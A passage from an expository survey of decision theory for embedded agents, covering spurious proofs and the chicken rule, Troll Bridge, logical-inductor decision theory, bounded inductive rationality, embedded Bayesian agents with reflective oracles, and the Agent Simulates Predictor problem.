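Spurious proofs can also come from outside the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from another program and, if the proof is valid, takes the act it shows to be best. The other program looks only for a proof of the sentence X: "Taking $5 pays 5, and doing anything else pays at most 5." If X is provable, the program finds the proof and the agent takes $5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't do anything else. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem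 PA proves X, and the agent takes $5.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If taking $10 sets off a long computation before the payout, a genuine proof that it is the better act has to include that computation, while the spurious proof can leave it out. An agent that looks first at acts with short proofs might therefore find the spurious proof first. Checking that proofs are valid doesn't protect the agent from spurious ones.

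### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed the usual fix, known as the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent asks the oracle, for each act, whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If PA proves this for some act, the agent immediately takes that act.

The rule blocks the five-and-ten argument at step 5. If PA proved that the agent takes $5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take $10, and the rule would make the agent take $10. PA would then have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound (if everything it proves is true). So if PA is sound, it never proves that the agent won't take an act, and the agent never finds spurious proofs that rely on such a result.

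Slepnev uses the chicken rule to complete the argument for one-boxing. Suppose PA proved that one-boxing pays $42. PA also proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and both can be true only if the agent doesn't one-box, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The rule would then make the agent one-box, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoff for each act, and it takes one box. More generally, if PA proves a payoff for every act, Slepnev's agent takes the act with the highest payoff.

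This protection has several drawbacks. The agent works only because PA can't prove what it will do. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and doubts that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is dangerous if the agent reasons from unsound axioms, because a false proof that it won't do something terrible would make it do that thing. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could immediately take any act to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this might give the act only an infinitesimal probability.

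### What a known search order determines

Benson-Tilsen shows that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for agents that know their own simple search order. In his model, the agent has finitely many acts, its payoff depends only on which act it takes, and PA can prove the true payoff of each act. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent asks about one payoff at a time, starting with its "first guess", and records the first one that PA proves.

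For each act, the agent records either the true payoff or its first guess. If it recorded any other payoff, PA would have proved two different payoffs for the act, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it. PA could then prove every payoff for that act, including the first guess, and the agent would have recorded the first guess before reaching the other payoff.

With two acts, the result is easy to state. Ties aside, the agent takes the worse act exactly when its first guess for the better act is lower than both the true payoff of the worse act and its first guess for the worse act. In the five-and-ten problem, this gives:

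| First guess for taking $5 | First guess for taking $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 3 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

With more acts, Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one act wins all of these pairwise comparisons, and the agent takes it.

It follows that only a search order that starts with the best possible payoff for every act guarantees the best act, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. If the agent's first guess for some act A is lower, another act can win the comparison however good A really is.

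Optimistic guessing has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take some act, it would also prove that the act leads to the best possible payoff, because anything follows from a false supposition. The agent would record that payoff and then have to take that act or another with the same recorded payoff. Soares and Fallenstein's agent also starts with the best outcome, so they can use this argument to show that it gets the best outcome that PA can prove attainable. Spurious proofs are still possible, but only when the agent gets the best possible outcome anyway.

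The guarantee applies only when the agent evaluates itself. Soares and Fallenstein give their algorithm the code of a different agent, which always picks Low from the acts High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this agent doesn't pick Med, so it also proves that if the agent picks Med, it gets 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it returns Med as the best act available. The algorithm therefore doesn't provide a general account of what would happen if a function returned a different output. It also requires a proof that a given act leads to a given outcome, and there may be no such proof when the world is random or when other agents are trying to prove what the agent will do.

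### Replacing the oracle with modal logic

Nobody can run an agent that needs an oracle, but we can often calculate what it would do. The method uses provability logic, a modal logic that treats □ as a basic symbol and has rules for what PA can prove about provability.

Let T be "the agent takes $10". In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with first guesses of 5 and 0 takes $10 unless PA proves that it doesn't:

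T ↔ ¬□¬T

Here ¬ means "not" and ↔ means "if and only if". An agent that uses the chicken rule, and checks it for $10 first, takes $10 if PA proves that it won't, or if PA doesn't prove that it will:

T ↔ □¬T or ¬□T

Both equations define T in terms of itself, but every T on the right is inside a □. (The agent can reason about the world program but not run it, while the world program can run the agent.) By a theorem of provability logic, any equation of this kind has a solution that doesn't mention T, called a fixed point. All solutions are provably equivalent, and a computer can find one.

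One can work out the truth value of T level by level. At level 0, every sentence of the form □X counts as true. At each higher level, □X counts as true only if X is true at all the lower levels. The values eventually stop changing, and T's final value is its actual truth value. PA proves T only if T is true at every level.

| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guesses 5 and 0 | false | false | false |
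| Chicken rule | true | false | true |

For the agent with first guesses of 5 and 0, T is false at every level, so PA proves that it takes $5. The agent with the chicken rule takes $10, but PA can't prove this, because T is false at level 1.

Modal UDT extends this method to any finite number of acts and outcomes. The agent finds every provable sentence of the form "if I take this act, this outcome follows" and takes the act paired with the best outcome. Comparing all the sentences makes a separate chicken rule unnecessary, for the same reason that optimistic guessing does.

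### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which the protection against spurious proofs leads to another strange result. In the version in Demski's 2019 post *Troll Bridge*, an agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which here means crossing when PA is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge is blown up and 0 for taking the stream.

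In a simple version, the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise takes the stream. Let B be the sentence "If the agent crosses, it gets −10."

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA also proves B, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can verify the proof that led the agent to cross, so it also proves that the agent does cross.
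5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then crossing leads to −10, which is what B states.
7. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □B → B. By Löb's theorem, it proves B.

Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent takes the stream. One reader gave a shorter version of the argument. If the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that PA was consistent. But PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up.

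The agent is right that it can't prove that crossing is safe, but its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong, because PA is in fact consistent. In Demski's probabilistic version, this certainty is a mistake that lowers the agent's payoff. The agent assigns probability zero to anything PA refutes, and a chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise, it chooses the act with the higher expected payoff, taking the stream if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

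Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent becomes certain of this and refuses to cross.

The agent would give up the chance of 10 however small the loss from being blown up, even if it were only 0.000001. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that probabilistic reasoning avoids a different obstacle, which Löb's theorem creates for agents that must prove their actions will meet some standard. Probabilistic reasoning doesn't help in Troll Bridge, because the agent still accepts the proof.

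Making the agent sometimes cross at random doesn't help either, because the troll can count a random crossing as a bad reason, and the same argument still applies. Demski reports that even a learning agent that has often crossed safely can eventually find the proof and stop crossing.

### A mistake or a rigged case

Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues that the agent reasons "causally backwards". The agent's proof search causes its act, but the agent reasons from the act back to what the search must have found. Intervening on a causal graph would cut that link, so crossing would have no bearing on whether PA is consistent.

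Demski compares this to the EDT agent's refusal to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The proof-based agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent.

Demski also gives the example of a chess player who sees that sacrificing her queen would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the sacrifice. In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be good evidence that the player's next moves will be dumb too. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks dumb because the player expects to bungle the moves after it.

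Some readers defended the agent by arguing that anyone who knows its code and sees it cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. On this view, the agent has reached the same conclusion about itself, and it has no stronger logic with which to rule that out. Demski thinks the disagreement over the purely proof-based agent depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to reason as if its act controlled whether PA is consistent.

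The problem is also arguably rigged. When a reader pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default, Demski changed the rule so that the troll would also blow up the bridge in that case. A troll that adjusts to each agent's code could make many reasonable agents look foolish. Demski doesn't claim that such situations are common and uses them only to test theories of counterfactuals.

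The objection that the problem is rigged is less convincing for the probabilistic version. There the agent could accept a tiny risk for a large gain, but it becomes certain that crossing leads to the worst outcome, based only on an argument that depends on the agent accepting its conclusion. An agent that ignored the proof and crossed to get the 10 would be safe.

### Attempts at repair

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma about how an agent would respond to a proof that it will take a certain action. An agent that would take the action is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while one that might defy the proof, as the chicken rule requires, is vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski adds that dropping the chicken rule would be a poor solution, because spurious proofs are a much more common problem than trolls.

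One idea is to use proof length to tell genuine consequences from spurious ones. Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that ψ would happen if φ were true whenever "if φ, then ψ" has a short proof and "if φ, then not ψ" has only a much longer one. Eisenstat devised the original Troll Bridge example as a counterexample. If the agent searches only proofs up to length *n*, the proof that crossing is bad has a length proportional to log *n*, while any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than *n*. The conjecture therefore implies that crossing would be bad.

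A proposal that appeared on LessWrong by February 2023 uses proof length to avoid the need for an oracle. For each act, the agent searches PA's proofs from shortest to longest until it finds one that establishes the act's payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the act, it takes the act immediately. So if PA is consistent, any proof that the agent won't take an act must be longer than the shortest proof of the act's payoff. An earlier version of proof-based UDT stopped searching at an arbitrary length, whereas in this proposal the limit depends on the problem. Nesov pointed out that the proposal is still a chicken rule, which its author acknowledged, and Troll Bridge was designed to defeat such rules.

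Changing the logic would address Löb's theorem directly. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three conditions that lead to the theorem in any system with self-referential sentences:

- The system can prove whatever follows from an implication and its first half, if it can prove both.
- Whatever it proves, it can prove that it proves.
- Its theorems are themselves among the things it can prove to be provable.

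Several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions and become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. The paper offers two new logics that avoid this. But PA meets all three conditions, so an agent that reasons in PA can't adopt this solution without giving up some of its ability to reason about its own proofs.

A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the five-and-ten problem to using the logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one, and suggests that alternatives shouldn't be hard to find. Another forum proposal offers one, in which the world program takes an agent as its input. The actual agent works out the payoff for a substitute that takes a given act in this situation and otherwise behaves like the agent. A substitute that always takes $10 obviously gets $10. Spurious proofs don't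 arise because this doesn't require supposing that the actual agent returns an output it doesn't return.

A reader objected that this is basically Pearl's do-operator, and that the agent might therefore fail on the very problems proof-based UDT was meant to solve. The proposal's author replied that it was meant only to handle simple decisions like five-and-ten, and acknowledged that the agent will defect against a program that cooperates only when the agent's cooperation depends on that program's own, because a substitute with a fixed act never meets that condition.

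Benson-Tilsen had also considered evaluating substitutes, and agreed that this gives the right payoffs when the world depends only on what the agent does. He decided against it because he wanted to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. As with FDT′, the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, substitution produces one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor's copy changes too. Whoever writes the world program must then find every such copy, which the proof search was supposed to do.

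One reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. It would also need a way to tell in advance which thoughts would be harmful.

Demski prefers to have the agent learn its counterfactual expectations from experience. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021) argues that these expectations should equal conditional ones, as in EDT, because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the agent, but it calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning". On Demski's approach, the agent's expectations for an act have to match what happens when it takes that act, but they don't have to agree with everything it can prove about acts it doesn't take. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can therefore expect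 the next one to hold, and cross it. A reader objected that such an agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence. Demski accepted this as necessary for a solution, because an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will refuse to cross.

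## Learning the correlation from evidence

A proof-based agent recognises a copy of itself only if it can prove that the two programs give the same answer. But a person who has seen two programs give the same answer a thousand times expects them to do so again, even if she can't follow their code. An agent could reason the same way if it assigned probabilities to statements about what programs, including itself, return, and updated them as it saw results.

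### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics, because a statement can never be more probable than anything it implies. (Schwarz's doubts about FDT's probabilities relied on the same rule.) If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, every statement implies that it is, so that claim must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use this example in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* to explain the need for logical inductors, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve over time.

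Garrabrant and his co-authors picture a logical inductor as a market. Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the algorithm posts prices at which it will buy or sell shares, and a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. Traders are programs that read the day's prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no reasonably fast one) exploits its prices. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover.

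The market has to learn patterns because a trader could otherwise profit from them. Suppose a fast program produces one theorem a day, each with a proof so long that the theorem prover will take years to find it. If the prices of these theorems stayed well below $1, a trader could buy a share every day and wait for the proofs. The price of each day's theorem must therefore approach $1 long before its proof arrives. Similarly, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" settles near 10 cents if no fast method predicts the digits.

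A logical inductor can also assign prices to statements about its own prices. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 80 cents". Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell if it is higher, because the statement is then false, so the price converges to 80 cents. An agent that bases its choices on the market needs this stability, because its output depends on the same prices that are meant to predict it.

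All these guarantees concern the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues also say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities, which a decision theory would need them to have.

### Conditioning on one's own output

The simplest decision rule for an agent with a logical inductor is evidential:

On day *n*, return the *a* that maximises Eₙ(U | A = *a*)

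A stands for the agent's output that day, U is its payoff, and Eₙ is the expected value according to that day's prices. The rule has the form of EDT but conditions on a logical statement about what a program returns.

Suppose the agent plays the twin prisoner's dilemma every day against a program that always gives the same answer, and the theorem prover eventually confirms each match. The price of "our outputs match today" must then approach $1. The probability of a mismatch, given that the agent cooperates, can't exceed the overall probability of a mismatch divided by the probability that the agent cooperates. If those two probabilities are 0.1% and 50%, the agent is at least 99.8% sure that its twin will cooperate if it does. It has learned the correlation without a graph or a proof. But if the market gives cooperation a probability of only 0.1%, the bound is 100%, so the agent could expect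 anything from cooperating.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this can fail badly. The example is again the choice between $5 and $10. A trader can bet on what follows from an act by combining ordinary shares. To bet at 30% that Y is true if X is, the trader buys one share in "X and Y" and sells 0.3 of a share in X. At prices that fit a conditional probability of 30%, the two trades cost nothing overall. If X is false, both kinds of share are worthless, so nobody gains or loses.

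Now suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes $5, and that it will get nothing if it takes $10. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader's first bet was correct, and it loses nothing on the second, which was wrong, because the agent never took the $10. The trader can place the same bets the next day, and no other trader has enough money to move the prices. The agent goes on taking $5 forever, and the market still meets the definition of a logical inductor.

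The result resembles the spurious proofs of the proof-based agents, except that here it comes from a self-sustaining price. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper that introduced the criterion, shows that conditioning a logical inductor on statements consistent with its axioms yields another logical inductor. That doesn't help with the $10, because once the agent has taken $5, "the output is $10" contradicts the axioms. So the guarantee constrains the agent's expectations only about the consequences of acts it takes.

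The construction shows only that some logical inductors have this fault. A commenter on the post explained that researchers look at such worst cases because the behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse precisely. The commenter added that the fault disappears in this simple problem if the prices have to respect propositional logic and everything already proved, since "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10" is easy to prove. The example represents problems where no such proof is within reach. Another reader proposed funding extra traders to keep the probability of every act above some minimum before each decision. This wouldn't work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

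### Exploring at random

The obvious fix is to make the agent explore. Each day, it uses a pseudorandom number to take each act with a small probability ε, and otherwise follows the rule. The false bet about the $10 then loses money whenever the agent explores, and the agent comes to take the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

An agent that makes many decisions will sometimes take a disastrous action while exploring. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that the agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because it was chosen at random, and a predictor may foresee one and not the other.

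In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the amount it takes, plus a much larger reward for being predicted to take $5. The predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. Suppose the reward is $100 times the market's probability that the agent will take $5, and the agent explores each act 1% of the time.

| What the agent usually does | Market's probability of $5 | Payoff on days it takes $5 | Payoff on days it takes $10 |
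|---|---|---|---|
| takes $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 |
| takes $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 |

The market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change the market's prediction. Whatever the agent usually does, it earns $5 more on days when it takes $10. It therefore learns to take $10 and earns $11 a day, when it could have earned $104. Its evidence is accurate for isolated, unpredictable acts, but the agent has to choose what to do as a rule.

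The twin case has the same result if the other player is an equally powerful program that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating. When the agent defects at random to explore, the imitator hasn't foreseen it and still cooperates, so defection looks profitable. The agent learns to defect, the imitator learns to expect this, and the agent sees no connection between its own choice and the imitator's. A predictor strong enough to foresee the exploration would preserve the correlation, because it would adjust its prediction on the days the agent explores.

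### Testing promises by acting on them

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines no payoffs for options the agent doesn't take. The agent faces a series of decisions, and for each one it picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

One reason for this choice is a problem in which knowing every payoff leads to a contradiction. Option *a*₀ has a payoff of ½. Option *a*₁ has a payoff of 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs and took the better option would take *a*₁ exactly when it takes *a*₀.

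On each round, the agent states an estimate of the reward it is about to get. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and attaches a number to it, called its promise. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
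- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent tests it by following its recommendation, and the rewards on those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The authors build such an agent from an auction. On each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays the bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much loses its wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis number *i* on round *n*. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again. But the average amount handed out per round shrinks to zero, which prevents the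 agent from overestimating its rewards on average in the long run.

In the choice between $5 and $10, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 (rescaled to fit the range) outbids one that recommends the $5 and promises $5. The agent may reject the first hypothesis only if it has taken the $10 and received less than promised. A claim that the $10 is worthless can't stop the agent from taking it, the way the rich trader's bet did, because a low promise doesn't win auctions.

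The same argument implies one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. If we divide the payoffs by $1,001,000 to fit the range, one box pays slightly over 0.999 and two boxes slightly under 0.001. Suppose a hypothesis recommends one box and promises 0.999. The agent gets at least that much whenever it tests the hypothesis, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate is at least 0.999, and since it doesn't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also be at least 0.999, which requires taking one box almost always.

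The argument requires the box to be full on every round, including tests, in which the agent takes one box. A predictor who can run the whole auction meets this condition, because the tests come from the same deterministic procedure as every other choice. If a weaker predictor can't foresee the tests, the box might be empty when the agent tries one-boxing, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

A running average of what each policy has earned can't replace promises, because it can favor a worse policy that was tested in more favorable rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses a number from a list and receives that number. One policy takes the largest number. Another takes the smallest number above ½ if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first policy mostly on lists with nothing above ½, the second will have the better average even though it is worse.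 A promise made for each round removes this bias, since the agent compares the reward with what the policy promised for that list.

They could also have removed the bias by testing at random. They admit that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, but decline to make it a requirement of rationality. The standard goal for agents that learn by random trials is to minimise regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability *p* gets ¼ + *p*/2 for one-boxing and *p*/4 more for two-boxing. Always one-boxing earns ¾ with a regret of ¼, while always two-boxing earns ¼ with no regret, so minimising regret means choosing the policy that earns least.

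Two such agents can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. In any two-player game, they can settle into any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, even though the agents care only about the current round. The proof constructs agents that cooperate most of the time and coordinate their tests. When one tests the hypothesis that defecting gives a higher payoff, the other plays the most damaging response, so the hypothesis fails. Cooperation can therefore be stable, but the coordination is built into the agents, and the theorem doesn't show that two agents designed separately would find it.

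The theory makes no claim about untaken options in any single round. It only ensures that the agent will test any hypothesis in the set that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects. The guarantee covers only that set, and the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses in it. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent could never test it.

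### One model for the agent and its world

Oesterheld and his co-authors say that decision theorists have no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT uses in Newcomb-like problems. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) derive these probabilities from a prior over whole universes. Each universe is a hypothesis that generates both what the agent perceives and what it does.

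A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, treats its own acts as free inputs, and revises its beliefs only when it perceives something. An embedded Bayesian agent revises its beliefs about the universe after each of its own acts as well. To choose, it finds the policy with the highest expected reward when it predicts each percept from its history and its latest act:

ρ(next percept | history, act)

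Here ρ is the average of all the universes, weighted by their current probabilities. An act can change the prediction either by causing something within a universe or by being evidence about which universe the agent is in. A causal version would update on percepts alone, so acts would no longer count as evidence about the universe. Meulemans and his co-authors prefer the evidential version, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it resembles today's large prediction models. They set FDT aside as hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

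Whether the second route matters depends on the prior. Two agents may share a subroutine because they have a common origin, like AI systems built from one base model, or because they found the same solution to similar problems. An agent that takes this possibility seriously gives extra weight to universes in which its own policy and the other agent's go together. The paper measures this "degree of functional similarity" for a universe as:

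log [w(policy and environment together) / (w(policy) × w(environment))]

Each w is a prior probability. Suppose an agent thinks that it and another player are each 50% likely to be a cooperator. If the two players' types were independent, the universe with two cooperators would have a probability of 25%. If the agent instead gives that universe 40%, the degree of similarity is log₂(0.40/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. When the degree of similarity is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a standard one.

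Meulemans and his co-authors argue that the measure shouldn't be zero. A universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so a prior that favours simplicity gives more weight to universes with similar agents. They prove that the Solomonoff prior, which weights each hypothesis by the length of its shortest program, always links the agent's policy to its environment in this way.

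### A twin who may not be a twin

Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. As in Soares and Fallenstein's version, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents don't know that they are identical. Each considers two hypotheses, that the other is an exact copy and that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own. Meulemans and colleagues solve this case for any prior. In the example used here, each agent starts out 20% confident that the other is a copy, and half the policies in the pool cooperate on the first round.

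If the agent cooperates, a copy will cooperate too, and an independent player will do so half the time. The expected payoffs on the first round are:

- Cooperate: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 2) = 1.2
- Defect: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.8

Both agents defect, which is evidence that they are copies. Let *m* be the share of policies in the pool that would have made all the moves so far. If the players are copies, a single draw accounts for both players' moves, and the evidence has probability *m*. If they are independent, it takes two draws and the probability is *m*². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a copy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*m*). Suppose that 50% of the policies in the pool would defect on the first round, 30% on the first two, 20% on the first three and 15% on the first four:

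| Round | *m* | Probability of a copy | Chance that an independent player cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 50% | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 33% | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 20% | 56% | 25% | 1.33 | 1.22 |

With these payoffs, cooperation is better exactly when the probability that the other agent is a copy is above 50%. Both agents switch to cooperation on the fourth round. Their simultaneous switch raises that probability to 83%, and they cooperate from then on. A causal agent with the same beliefs would never switch.

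The result is sensitive to the prior. If 30% of the policies in the pool always defected, *m* would never fall below 30%, the probability of a copy would never exceed 45%, and two identical agents would defect forever.

The calculation on the fourth round also depends on what happens if the agent cooperates, which neither agent has done before. Three rounds of mutual defection support the "copy" hypothesis, that the other player does whatever the agent does. They would equally support the hypothesis that the other player defects whatever the agent does. The agent uses the evidence to decide how much weight to give "copy", but it expects cooperation in return for cooperation because its prior contains that hypothesis and not the other.

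### A different equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies, with those held fixed. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, because each player would gain by defecting alone. Meulemans and his co-authors define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each agent's policy is a best response according to its own joint model of itself and the world, and that model correctly predicts what actually happens.

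Suppose an agent's model gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε, mutual defection a probability of ε, and the two mixed outcomes a probability of zero. Under this model, the other player is certain to defect if the agent defects, however small ε is, so cooperating is the best response. If two agents with this model both cooperate, they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, and the model's prediction becomes exactly right as ε shrinks to zero. In the correlated equilibrium of standard game theory, by contrast, players act on signals from a shared source, and a player who considers ignoring its signal assumes that the others will still follow theirs.

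The agents reach such an equilibrium, to within any margin of error, if their priors meet two conditions. Each prior must give positive probability to the universe the agent is in, a condition the paper calls a grain of truth. It must also give positive probability to every possible history, so that the agent can condition on any act.

A standard Bayesian agent can also cooperate if it starts with enough confidence that its environment copies its moves. It then believes that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate, which is false in a game with simultaneous moves. In the general setting, where agents don't know the rules that generate their rewards, standard and embedded agents have exactly the same subjective equilibria. The embedded agent's advantage is that its belief, "we run the same program", can be true. A high prior on that belief is also easier to justify than a high prior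 on an environment contrived to copy the agent's moves.

### Agents that predict each other

The grain of truth is hard to supply because the universe contains the agents themselves. Suppose two players each list the policies the other might be following and compute a best response. The first player's response may not be on the second player's list. If the second player adds it, that player's beliefs and best response change, and the new response may be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy changes the first player's response again, and so on without end.

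Even a very large set of hypotheses can leave out copies of the agent itself. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, gives weight to every environment that a broad class of programs can generate. No program in that class can compute what AIXI will choose, so AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI in it.

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoid the regress by answering queries about machines that use the same oracle. A machine can query whether the probability that machine T outputs 1 on input *x* is greater than *p*, where T may itself use the oracle or be the machine making the query. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. This allows it to handle a machine that queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and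 1 if it is "no". A definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly ½ and either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a consistent set of answers exists for all such machines at once. An agent with access to the oracle can therefore include in its hypotheses other agents that use the oracle to predict it.

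The Reflective Universal Inductor of Meulemans and colleagues applies the same idea to the agent's prediction model. The model is a weighted average over all machines of a restricted type. These machines can query whether the model gives more than probability *p* to a given next bit after a given history, so the model can make predictions about agents that rely on its own predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists here too.

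When a machine runs forever without giving an output, a reflective oracle may treat it as if it had output 0 or 1, which adds arbitrary amounts to an agent's predictions. The new inductor leaves such machines out, but all agents that use it must have the same prior. They can also consult it only a limited number of times for each act, so they can't plan over an infinite future. Instead, they plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use the model's prediction of their own behaviour for the rest. Neither device is an algorithm that a computer could run to completion, although for some reflective oracles a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, without ever signalling that they have.

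With either device, an agent's predictions converge to the truth about what will actually happen, including what the other agents will do, but not necessarily to the truth about what would happen if the agent acted differently. For example, an agent that wrongly believes any departure from its usual policy leads to catastrophe will never depart from it, and so will never discover the mistake. Meulemans and his co-authors prove that, in every environment, beliefs like this can make any set of deterministic policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Giving every act positive probability ensures that the agent has an expectation about each one, but that expectation may be inaccurate.

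They recommend more active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. They leave adapting this to embedded agents for future work. If a twin can't foresee the random pick, the agent will again be learning from acts that are no longer correlated with the twin's.

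## When further computation makes an agent do worse

Agents that search for proofs and agents that use logical inductors both improve their beliefs by computing for longer. But in some problems, an agent that computes for longer earns less, because it works out the fact its choice was supposed to influence.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, that has the usual boxes and payoffs but gives the agent more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program. She knows only that the agent follows UDT and how much computing power it has, and she predicts its choice from that. The agent can fully simulate the predictor.

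1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out what she predicted.
2. The prediction now has probability 1, and it keeps that probability whether the agent supposes that it takes one box or two.
3. With the contents of box B fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. It would do so whichever prediction the simulation had shown.
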